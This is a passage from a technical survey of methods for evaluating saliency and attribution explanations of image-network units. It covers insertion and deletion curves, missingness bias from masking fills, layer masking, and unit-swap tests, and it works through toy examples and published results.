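For ProtoTree, the standard highlight was hardly better than a random one, and it would have misled anyone auditing the classifier. In the enlarged maps, 35.4% of the prototypes focused almost entirely on the background, which looks like a serious bias, but with PRP only 0.5% did. Overlap with the bird could not have shown which method was right, since a network may well rely on branches and sky. The removal test gives a reason to prefer PRP.

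The random map in the ProtoPNet row shows why the control is necessary. Blacking out at most 2% of the pixels at random reduced the similarity by 23% on average, so a drop of that size is not evidence for an explanation. The control is imperfect, because random pixels are scattered while an enlarged map produces a compact patch. A patch of the same shape in another place would have been a better comparison.

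The test's 2% limit on the area removed also affects the scores. When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the test to 10% of the image, using PRP, the average similarity fell below a fifth of its starting value at around 2% for this ProtoPNet but only at around 7% for ProtoTree. Many of the ProtoTree prototypes depended on a larger area than the original test removed. Almost all of them stayed near their full similarity when up to 1% was removed, then dropped at different points as the area grew. The average of 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.28, combines prototypes that had already lost most of their similarity with others that had hardly changed.

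### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two curves that measure a class score across all areas, so the result doesn't depend on a single one. The same procedure works for a hidden unit. The insertion curve plots the output as the original pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image in order of claimed importance. The deletion curve plots the output as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order. A good order should make the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early.

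The area under each curve condenses it into one number. If r_k is the recovery after k of N steps, then joining the points with straight lines gives

area = (1/N) · Σ (r_(k−1) + r_k) / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N. A high area is good for insertion, and a low area is good for deletion.

The toy face has three parts to put in order. Since the two eyes are interchangeable, there are only three orders that behave differently:

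| Order | Activation during insertion | Area | Activation during deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first eye, nose, second eye | 0, 6, 10, 10 | 0.70 | 10, 10, 6, 0 | 0.70 |
| B: first eye, second eye, nose | 0, 6, 6, 10 | 0.57 | 10, 10, 2, 0 | 0.57 |
| C: nose, first eye, second eye | 0, 2, 10, 10 | 0.57 | 10, 6, 6, 0 | 0.57 |

Order A scores better on insertion and order B scores better on deletion, because the eyes are redundant. Once one eye is visible, adding the second does not raise the activation, so it is best to insert the nose next. But the activation stays at 6 or more as long as one eye is visible, so deleting both eyes before the nose lowers it fastest. Both results describe the unit correctly, and making either test more precise would not make them agree.

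Orders B and C produce the same two areas, although B starts with an eye and C starts with the nose. Their curves differ, since after one insertion B has reached 6 and C only 2. Publishing only the areas hides this difference. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, a common way to combine them, gives zero for all three orders.

The area to expect from a worthless explanation, one that ranks the parts at random, depends on the unit. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) proves that if a function is additive, meaning that each part contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, a random order gives on average the area under the straight line between the curve's endpoints, which is 0.5 on the recovery scale. The toy unit is not additive, and its average over all possible orders is 0.61 for both insertion and deletion. A random order therefore looks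 better than the straight line on insertion and worse on deletion. The paper proves that these two differences always cancel on average. Compared with the chance level of 0.61, order A is better on insertion and worse on deletion, while B and C are the reverse. Running many random orders through the actual unit is safer than assuming a chance level of 0.5.

Shapley values do not provide an independent order for judging the two tests on the toy face. They average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could appear, and they give both eyes and the nose the same value, 3.33. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) cites an example in which ranking by the exact Shapley values gives a worse area than another ranking, and it describes the area as a proxy for importance because there is no ground truth to compare it with.

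Insertion and deletion scores also disagree on real networks. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of class scores in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Grad-CAM, which sums a late layer's activation maps weighted by their influence on the class score, had the better insertion area, at 0.627 against 0.591 for their own method, AHA. AHA was well ahead on deletion, where lower is better, at 0.174 against 0.275. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method that came first on one metric often came last on another. Besides redundancy, different fills may contribute to such conflicts. Petsiuk and colleagues, for instance, used a blurred image for insertion and a constant colour for deletion.

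### Patches that activate and patches that matter

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used an insertion test to compare two ways of explaining sparse autoencoder latents. They studied CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer from a system trained to match images with captions. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one by a vector. In every layer, self-attention lets each patch's vector take in information from all the other patches. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, using 500 million patches from the ImageNet training images.

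The usual way to explain a latent is to highlight the image patches where its activation is highest. Causal Feature Explanation, proposed by Han and colleagues, instead uses an attribution method to trace the activation back to the input patches. The two methods can highlight very different patches. One latent, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background, while attribution highlighted some spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph.

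To find out which highlight was better, they inserted patches into a blank image in order of either attribution or activation. The attribution order recovered the latent's activation faster across the layers. The best of the four attribution methods was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to self-attention. The others were integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from masked inputs. Attribution had a small advantage even for latents that fired on the patches containing their evidence.

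Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches lay away from the evidence. They found few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. If those 100 latents are like a random sample of that layer, the true share could be from about 9% to 22%. Mistakes in judging the latents would add to this uncertainty, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

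The insertion results appear as curves, and the text doesn't give the areas under them, sample sizes or any measure of spread. We therefore can't tell whether attribution helped with most latents or helped a lot with a few. The experiment also tests only whether the highlighted patches are sufficient to activate a latent. Han and colleagues say that the "Despair" latent fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Because this claims that both are necessary, it needs a removal test, in which hiding either the pills or the face should make the activation disappear.

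The 14% figure should not be applied to convolutional networks, because a transformer latent can fire far from its evidence much more easily. A single self-attention step can carry information across the whole image, whereas a convolutional layer can carry it only as far as its filter reaches. But the ProtoTree highlights showed that the problem is not unique to transformers.

### Circular tests

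Some methods choose a region using the same test that is meant to check it. For example, the search for a preservation mask maximises f(x_m), so the mask will almost certainly do well in a keep test with the same fill. Fong and colleagues blurred the hidden pixels during their search, so a keep test with the same blur would only confirm that the search had worked. Control regions do not help, because the search is already designed to find the region that scores highest.

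Testing the best-scoring region again with the same fill can overstate its recovery. Suppose 100 regions of an image all have a true recovery of 0.2, but the network's reaction to the fill adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best region will show a recovery of about 0.45. Repeating the test with the same fill gives 0.45 again, but a new fill with unrelated errors would give 0.2 on average.

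Schinagl and colleagues trained a network, AHA, directly on the test measures, so that it produces heatmaps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area. An optional refinement continues this optimisation on the image being explained. For a vision transformer, three refinement steps raised the insertion area from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the deletion area from 0.138 to 0.121. These gains show that the optimisation succeeded, but they are not independent evidence that the refined heatmaps describe the classifier better.

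A method can get the best score on a deletion test by finding pixels whose removal disrupts the network's classification. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog lost most of its class score after one method removed 10% of the pixels, although the dog still looked almost intact. The other two methods compared, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, did not cause such failures. Schinagl and colleagues rank grid cells instead of single pixels during training, partly to stop AHA from exploiting this weakness.

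One remedy is to test with a different fill. Schinagl and colleagues compared TIS, which measures the effect of removing sets of patches, with MDA, which searches each image for the patch order that does best on the metrics. Under MDA's own protocol, which uses a blurred image for insertion, MDA had an insertion area of 0.856 and TIS had 0.761. When they averaged over black, grey and blurred fills, TIS had 0.638 and MDA had 0.611. We would expect this reversal if part of MDA's advantage depended on its fill. However, the first comparison used 5,000 high-confidence images and the second used 50,000 images without that restriction, so the choice of images may also have contributed.

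Tests with different fills can still share an error, because the outline of the mask stays the same. A round hole that looks like an eye in grey may also look like one in black. A poor result with the new fill also does not prove that the region was wrong, because the new fill may itself distort the unit's response.

A researcher can also keep the fill but use perturbations that the search did not use, such as shifting the mask by a few pixels, redrawing it at a different resolution, or removing random pieces of the region. These tests will expose a mask that works only because of an exact pattern of pixels. They are less informative if the search already included similar variations. For example, Fong and Vedaldi shifted images slightly during their search, and Schinagl and colleagues varied the size and position of the grid during training.

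A third option is to choose a region with one test and check it with another, such as running a removal test on a preservation mask. A large loss would be good independent evidence, but a small loss is harder to interpret. In the toy face, the best preservation mask with an area of 2 keeps one eye and the nose, and recovers the full activation. Removing that region loses only 0.4, because the other eye is still there, whereas removing both eyes would lose 0.8. The mask therefore gets a mediocre result in the removal test even though the region it keeps is sufficient. Choosing a mask for both properties at once would avoid this, but would leave neither test as an independent check.

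Schinagl and colleagues had trained AHA on insertion and deletion, so they evaluated it with other metrics. On ROAD, which replaces removed regions with a noisy interpolation from their surroundings, AHA scored 0.555, narrowly ahead of TIS at 0.543. On MAS, which depends on the size of the heatmap's values as well as their order, AHA came second with 0.471, behind MDA at 0.497. These checks are useful, but both metrics still add and remove pixels according to the heatmap, so they are not wholly separate from the training objective.

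Fong and colleagues used the pointing game, a test without masking in which a method scores a hit if the highest point of its heatmap falls within an object that people have marked. Their method scored 88.0% with the VGG-16 network on a standard set of photographs, but always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. The test measures agreement with people's outlines, so a correct explanation of a network that recognised cows by the grass would count as a miss. A hidden unit usually has no outline to compare with, because nobody knows in advance what the unit should respond to.

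## What should replace the removed pixels?

A convolutional network needs a value at every position of its input, so a researcher who removes part of an image has to put something else there. The unit then reacts to both the loss of the old content and the addition of the new. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the distortion caused by the replacement "missingness bias".

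### Why no fill is neutral

Jain and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement colour is arbitrary if the researcher masks only part of the image or if the network's layers add constants, and in practice both usually apply. This holds even for black, which can seem neutral because a value of zero adds nothing to a weighted sum. It also holds for grey, which can seem neutral for the same reason in networks that subtract the average colour first.

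A flat patch also creates edges where it meets the rest of the image, and a unit that detects edges can respond to them. Take an early unit that outputs the brightness on its left minus the brightness on its right, or zero if the result is negative. On a clear sky with a brightness of 0.8, it outputs 0. If a researcher paints the right side grey, with a brightness of 0.5, the unit outputs 0.3. If they use black, it outputs 0.8.

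Blur avoids sharp edges but keeps colours and layout. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and could still roughly tell what many of the photographs showed. Blurring grass this way would barely change the response of a unit that responds to large green areas, so a removal test would wrongly suggest that the grass didn't matter. Recovery would also be unreliable, because f(x) and f(b) would be almost equal.

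Filling each segment of an image with its own average colour has a similar weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments and found that this one hid less from the classifier than using a single colour for every segment. The problem grew as the segments became smaller and more uniform, and filling one-pixel segments this way would leave the image unchanged.

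Random noise destroys colour and layout, but its fine texture can activate a unit that responds to gravel or fur. A generative model can fill the gap with something smooth and plausible instead, but it may restore the removed feature. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a dog's snout, which the model may redraw if a snout is the most likely thing to fill the gap. A unit that responds to snouts would then stay active, and the removal test would wrongly indicate that it doesn't need the snout.

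If hiding part of an image raises a unit's activation, though, the rise may be a real property of the unit and not an artefact. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that activate when a concept is absent, and the toy unit likewise activates more strongly without a caption.

### Why a blank control does not cancel the artefact

Suppose the toy face unit, f = max(0, 8·max(e1, e2) + 4n − 6w − 2), also reacts to mask borders, so that a border adds 3 before the ReLU. Keeping only the first eye should give 8 − 2 = 6, but the border raises this to 9, so recovery rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

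Subtracting a control does not recover the 6 in this example. The control is a blank patch of the same shape, which has the border but not the eye. It gives −2 + 3 = 1, and subtracting this from 9 leaves 8.

The subtraction fails because the border has a different effect on each image. Without an eye, the sum before the ReLU is −2, so 2 of the border's 3 points only bring the unit up to zero, and 1 point shows. With an eye, the sum is already positive, so all 3 points show. Other artefacts cause other errors:

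| Effect of the mask | First eye kept | Blank control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Border adds 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Border subtracts 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fill looks like an eye | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the third row, the control shows no artefact, although the border has halved the response. In the last row, the original measurement was right, and the subtraction makes it wrong.

It is often better to measure the border's effect while the unit is active. Drawing the border on the full face raises f from 10 to 13, so the border adds 3 points, and subtracting them gives the right answer, 9 − 3 = 6. But this works here only because the border's effect is constant whenever the toy unit is above zero. The eye-like fill would pass the same check, since adding a third eye to the full face changes nothing. If the researcher used this fill to replace both real eyes, f would stay at 10,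 when the nose alone should give 2.

A deep unit has many ReLUs between it and the pixels, so these interactions can occur at every layer. A low activation on a blank control therefore doesn't prove that the fill is harmless, but the control is still worth running because a high activation is a clear warning that it isn't.

### How strongly networks react to masking

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on class predictions in two networks, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class collection. They divided each image into patches of 16×16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either at random or in order of salience. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer, they deleted the vectors that represent the patches without replacing them.

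As the black patches spread, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. They changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main explanation. Filling the patches with average grey or random colours gave similar results. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. ViT-S often kept its original prediction, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

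This bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested explanations from LIME, a method that hides random sets of patches and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. For ResNet-50 and ViT-S, they removed the patches ranked highest by four explanations: the network's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at roughly the same rate whichever explanation was used. Masks optimised with Fong and Vedaldi's method also did no better than random ones. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation was clearly the best.

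Deleting patches is a good option for transformers, but it isn't perfectly neutral. Self-attention weights across the patches add up to 1, so the remaining patches share the weight that the deleted ones had. A deleted patch also has no activation to read. The "Despair" latent that Han and colleagues described fired on a patch of bare floor, so a researcher who kept only the spilled pills would have deleted the patch where it was active.

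Using a transformer does not solve the problem either if the researcher paints patches black. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out patches biased ViT-S less than it biased ResNet-50, but more than deleting the patches did. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible.

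To quantify the bias, they compare how often a classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean images. If p_c is the share of clean images assigned to class c, and q_c is the share of masked ones, then

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

A classifier that calls 50% of clean scans healthy, but 90% of masked ones, has a bias of 0.37. The bias stays at zero if equal numbers of scans switch in each direction, so it misses changes that cancel out. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by training a small linear correction on the network's class scores. This doesn't change anything inside the network, so it can't correct a hidden unit.

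Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, asked whether common removal tests can tell real attribution methods from random maps. They removed between 10% and 50% of the pixels in order of claimed importance and computed the area under each method's curve. They then rescaled the areas and measured the distance between the average for the real methods and the area for a random map. A higher number means a clearer separation:

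| What happens to the pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

When the average colour replaced the removed pixels, real methods and random maps were almost indistinguishable on AlexNet. On a vision transformer, deletion scored 0.19, while the other three scored between 0.54 and 0.59.

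Cohen and colleagues propose the test in the inpainting row. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaints the important patches as the classifier's second choice of class, and the test counts a success only if the classifier switches to that class. This separates the methods better on these convolutional networks, but the resulting ranking isn't necessarily right. The older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while inpainting favoured methods such as Grad-CAM. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels do well in the older tests by pushing the image outside the network's normal range. But they also report that the generator handles isolated pixels poorly, so their own test may penalise scattered maps for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

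The method also doesn't transfer easily to hidden units, which have no second choice of class. If the classifier's top two choices are both breeds of dog, the repainted face will still have eyes, and a hidden unit that responds to eyes may stay just as active.

All these experiments measured class outputs. A network computes its class scores from hidden units, so if masking changes the scores, it must have changed some of those units, but the results do not show which ones or by how much. A small shift in the scores can change the predicted class, so we can't use these results to estimate how far off a recovery figure is.

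How likely a mask border is to affect a hidden unit depends partly on the unit's depth. The border often lies outside an early unit's small receptive field, where it has no effect, but most borders fall inside the much larger receptive field of a deep unit.

### When a search finds the artefact

An optimised mask can exploit such artefacts, as the one with swirls along the rim of a cup did. Fong and Vedaldi produced that mask using a constant colour, noise and blur together, so combining fills doesn't guarantee a sensible mask. They also found that a constant colour and noise caused this problem more easily than blur, because those two fills allow sharp contrasts.

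A more natural fill doesn't rule it out either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* used simple inpainting to avoid visible artefacts, and its removal test still went wrong on the mountain dog.

### Masking every layer

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to ignore missing patches. Their method, layer masking, hides the region again at each layer instead of filling it once at the start. At each convolution, it works as follows:

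1. Set the hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a strip of hidden positions along the border with the average of their visible neighbours, working outwards until the strip is at least as wide as the filter.
3. Apply the convolution with its original weights.
4. Mark an output position as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and pass the new mask to the next layer.

Where the network averages a whole activation map, the method divides that average by the fraction of the map that is visible, so that a smaller visible area doesn't automatically lower the result.

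One experiment tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet by masking more and more of each image and computing the area under the accuracy curve. When 16×16 patches were removed in random order, the area was 0.181 with black, 0.240 with grey and 0.577 with layer masking. Removing the most salient patches first did less damage than random removal with both colours, giving areas of 0.340 with black and 0.374 with grey. Random removal scatters squares across the image in a crossword-like pattern, whereas the most salient patches tend to form one connected hole.

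Most of layer masking's advantage over grey came from the strip along the border. Averaged over several ways of dividing and ordering the patches, layer masking scored 0.560 with the strip and 0.450 without it, while grey scored 0.440. In an example from an early block of ResNet-50, the activation map had a bright line along the top edge of the mask when the hidden area contained zeros, and adding the strip removed the line. This is direct evidence of the border artefact inside a network, although it comes from a single picture.

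Layer masking doesn't always score highest. For a ResNet-50 whose training images had included grey patches, filling with grey scored 0.723 on random patches and layer masking scored 0.605. The best fill thus depends on the network's training images, so a tester should find out whether they included masked ones.

Layer masking is attractive for hidden convolutional units because it works on activation maps and keeps the unit's weights. When nothing is masked, it gives exactly the original activation. But the published scores measure how well the network keeps its class predictions under masking, and a high score doesn't prove that a particular hidden unit behaves normally. The strip also adds invented content, which could falsely activate a unit that responds to smooth surfaces.

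### What the shape of the mask reveals

Even a neutral fill colour leaves the outline of the removed object visible. If a researcher cuts out a pair of sunglasses along its outline and fills the hole with black, the result still looks like sunglasses. A unit that responds to this shape will stay active, so the sunglasses will appear not to matter in a removal test.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to isolate the effect of shape on class predictions. They masked each object along its outline, then cut the mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner, which kept the masked area the same but destroyed the shape. Of the methods they compared, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the outline mask and the highest with the rearranged one, so they concluded that layer masking leaks the least information about shape. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate shape, because rearranging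 the pieces also uncovers parts of the object, and layer masking may simply help the network use what is visible.

Colour and shape can also combine to mislead. When prairie grouse were blacked out, the classifier often labelled them "black grouse", a different bird. A tester who saw only the fall in the prairie grouse score might attribute all of it to the missing feathers.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leakage with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

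I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the filled image gives about the class. The first term on the right, which the test is meant to measure, is what the image adds once the mask is known. The second term is what the mask alone reveals. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is obvious from the filled image, for example when the fill is a colour that occurs nowhere else.

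In an example from Rong and colleagues, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good explanation highlights the object, which is then masked. If the two sides are equally likely, the class carries one bit of information, and the position of the hole reveals all of it even if the visible pixels reveal nothing. A classifier trained on the masked images could therefore score 100%, which would make the explanation look worthless.

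Their test, ROAD, reduces this leakage by filling the removed pixels with noisy interpolation, which makes the mask hard to infer from the filled image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to its standard tests for this reason and repeats it with three random seeds. The standard deviations were at most 0.003, so the random draws made little difference. However, all three runs used the same interpolation rule, so their agreement can't show that the rule is neutral.

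### Why retraining tests a different unit

A network may perform poorly on masked images because its training data contained none. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by removing the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every image, training a new network on the results, and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the explanation identified pixels that carried important information.

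In a variant, Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches during training. The retrained ResNet-50's predictions changed much less under masking, and its LIME explanations now did better than random ones. This supports the view that missingness bias had spoiled the original test.

But the retrained network has different weights, and Jain and colleagues warn that findings about it may not hold for the original. This objection is decisive for hidden units. If retraining starts from random weights, channel 40 of the new network may have nothing in common with channel 40 of the old one. If it starts from the old weights, what channel 40 computes may still change.

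Suppose a researcher hides the eyes in every picture and retrains the toy unit to detect faces. Training might raise the weight on the nose from 4 to 12, so that the nose alone gives 12 − 2 = 10. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the eyes were unnecessary to the original unit, which gives only 2 without them. Retraining shows that a nose is enough to recognise a face in these pictures, but it can't test an explanation of the original unit.

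A developer can avoid this substitution by including masking in the original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did so for a language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing image network.

### Choosing fills and reporting the results

No fill is neutral, so a tester should use several with different weaknesses, such as average grey, a strong blur and an inpainted background. Black, white and grey are a poor set because all three leave a flat patch with the same outline. Someone should check that inpainting hasn't put the feature back, ideally without knowing the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, layer masking is a useful addition.

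Control regions should have the same shape as the selected part, including any holes and scattered pixels. An easy way to do this is to move the mask to another place in the same image. The tester can also compare a mask cut along the object's outline with a rectangular or soft-edged one. If the activation differs a lot between masks that all hide the object, either the mask's shape is affecting the unit or the larger masks also cover something else the unit responds to.

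The tester can also check whether the fill disturbs the layers below the unit. On a few thousand ordinary images, the tester can record the level that each channel exceeds at only 0.1% of positions, then count how often the masked images exceed it. If the rate rises to 2%, with most of the high values along the border of the filled region, the fill is probably disturbing the network. Unusually low activity in a channel is also a warning sign, since a flat patch may suppress activity that every natural image produces. This check can miss unusual combinations of normal values, and it would not detect a fill that repaints the snout.

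The report should give the results for each fill separately. If a region's recovery in a keep test is 0.9 with grey, 0.6 with blur and 0.3 with inpainting, the average of 0.6 doesn't show that recovery depends on the fill. Results of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 have the same average but are much better evidence that the region itself keeps the unit active.

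## Does the explanation change when a different unit is explained?

A region can pass keep and removal tests with several fills even if it isn't specific to the unit being explained. In a photograph of a bird against a plain sky, most active units in a deep layer probably depend on the bird, so keeping it preserves their activations and removing it lowers them. A method that outlined the bird for every unit would therefore do well in both tests. The unit-swap test can detect such a method. A researcher explains a second unit on the same image and measures how much the explanation changes.

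### Setting up the swap

1. Explain unit A on an image that activates it strongly.
2. Choose a unit B in the same layer that is also active and has an overlapping receptive field. Two channels at the same grid position are ideal, because their theoretical receptive fields are identical.
3. Explain B with the same method, settings and area.
4. Explain A again after a change that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a shift of one pixel.
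5. Compare A with B, and A with its own repeat, over many images and pairs of units.

If A and B sit at opposite corners of the grid, their explanations will differ simply because the units receive input from different parts of the image. Step 2 prevents a method from passing for this reason. Step 4 is needed because a noisy method produces a different explanation on each run, even for the same unit. If A's explanation resembles its own repeat more than it resembles B's, that is evidence that the method responds to the choice of unit.

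The overlap ratio from Network Dissection (shared area divided by combined area) measures how similar two regions of equal area are. Two independent random selections of 20% of the pixels share about 4% of the image and together cover about 36%, so they score about 0.11 by chance. For heatmaps, researchers often use rank correlation or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two pictures by their average, their contrast and how their values vary together.

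### Swapping neurons in AlexNet

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran an early version of this test on three methods that pass a signal backwards: the deconvolutional network, the gradient, and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. All three start from a chosen neuron, but they also use information that the network recorded while processing the image, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call bottleneck information. All three use the pooling switches, which record which of several neighbouring values was the largest. The gradient and the hybrid also use the ReLU masks, which record which values were positive. The result therefore depends on both the neuron e and the recorded information r.

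Mahendran and Vedaldi kept r fixed, as computed from a photograph of a house, and changed only e. At both AlexNet's last pooling layer and its final layer of class scores, they started the backward pass from the most active neuron, then a random second neuron that still produced a non-zero picture, and finally a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The pictures barely changed, particularly in the final layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that these methods "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons".

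Holding r fixed matched what happens in practice. The switches and masks depend on the image and the network's weights, so anyone who explains two units on the same image uses the same r for the layers below them.

The recorded switches and masks, r, could dominate the explanation because they determine which routes the signal can take back to the pixels. The choice of neuron only determines how much signal enters each route, and in a deep network those routes split and merge many times. Choosing one of a thousand class neurons also provides only about 10 bits of information, whereas the masks contain a yes or no for every ReLU in the network.

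Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. If the strengths of the waves are random but their positions stay the same, the edges of the original picture are still recognisable. Similarly, the switches and masks preserve where things were in the image, even when the signal passing through them is arbitrary.

They also trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's output, with different amounts of recorded information. The reconstruction error with both switches and masks was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. So the recorded information helps to reconstruct the image, but this experiment doesn't measure how much any one neuron contributes to a backward picture.

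A visualization can also seem specific to a neuron for two other reasons. Researchers usually choose an image because it activates the neuron strongly, so even a plain redrawing of that image shows something relevant. And the visualization covers only the neuron's receptive field, so it looks like a selected region. When Mahendran and Vedaldi rescaled the intensities of one such visualization, they found that the faint signal extended across a much larger area.

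The pictures still have some use, because the gradient and the hybrid tend to highlight whatever foreground object is present. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them as the starting point for a segmentation algorithm on 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the average overlap with human outlines was 57.1% for the gradient, 55.6% for the hybrid and 48.3% for the deconvolutional network, compared with 46.3% for a fixed blob. Someone might therefore trust a picture because it highlights the bird, even though the picture for another neuron would have highlighted the bird too.

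The evidence for the lack of selectivity is largely visual. Mahendran and Vedaldi show the swap for one photograph, with more examples in a supplement, and give no similarity score. They also adjusted the intensity range of each picture for display, which can hide differences in overall strength.

Later measurements support their conclusion for two of the methods but complicate it for the gradient. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained two randomly chosen VGG-16 class scores for each of 10,000 images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network. The two papers may disagree about the gradient because they looked at different properties, since two speckled maps can cover the same object even if they differ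 at almost every pixel.

### Why the image reappears

Nie and colleagues also explain mathematically why guided backpropagation redraws the image. Their basic case is a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of outputs. All weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, and there are N filters. Let y be one patch of the image, w_i the i-th filter, and v_i the weight that connects this filter's output at the patch to the explained unit. Up to a scaling factor, guided backpropagation sends this signal back to the patch:

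(1/N) · Σ_i max(0, v_i) · w_i · [w_i·y > 0]

The square bracket is 1 if the filter was active on the patch and 0 otherwise. It leaves only filters that point broadly in the same direction as y. Their sideways components cancel when N is large, so what remains points along y:

(c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖ = (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖

The signal sent back for each patch is therefore approximately a copy of that patch, and together the copies reconstruct the image. The explained unit affects the result only through v_i, and max(0, v_i) has the same average for every unit, so the result does not depend on which unit is explained.

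The plain gradient uses v_i instead of max(0, v_i). Since v_i averages 0, the copies cancel and only noise remains. The deconvolutional network keeps max(0, v_i) but lacks the square bracket, so it also gives noise in this simple network. The image reappears when max-pooling is added, because pooling tends to select positions where a filter was active, which largely restores the bracket.

The approximation needs many filters relative to the size of each filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that, when each filter has 3×3×3 values, at most around a thousand filters are needed for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7×7×3 values produced a recognisable cat. A random network in which every hidden neuron took the whole image as input produced noise, even with 4,096 hidden neurons.

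The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are not independent random draws. For trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues argue more loosely that the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that the rest of the image reappears regardless of the class. As support, they show that the weights into two neurons of the first fully connected layer have very similar histograms. But a histogram does not show which input each weight applies to, so two neurons with the same histogram can depend on different inputs. The measured distances between maps are better evidence for trained networks than this argument.

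Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. On VGG-16, the method's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photograph containing both animals. They prove that, under certain conditions, multiplying many non-negative matrices makes every starting signal converge to the same direction.

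A tiny example shows the effect. Suppose two units sit above a stack of layers with two units each, and every layer passes 60% of a unit's relevance straight down and 40% across:

| Layers passed | Relevance shares starting from A | Starting from B | Difference in the first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 0.008 |

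After the backward pass has gone through three layers, the explanation hardly depends on which unit was explained. We expect this problem to be weaker for early hidden units, which have fewer layers beneath them. Small filters also slow the mixing across positions. Sixt and colleagues found that only DeepLIFT avoided the problem among the modified backward methods they tested. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

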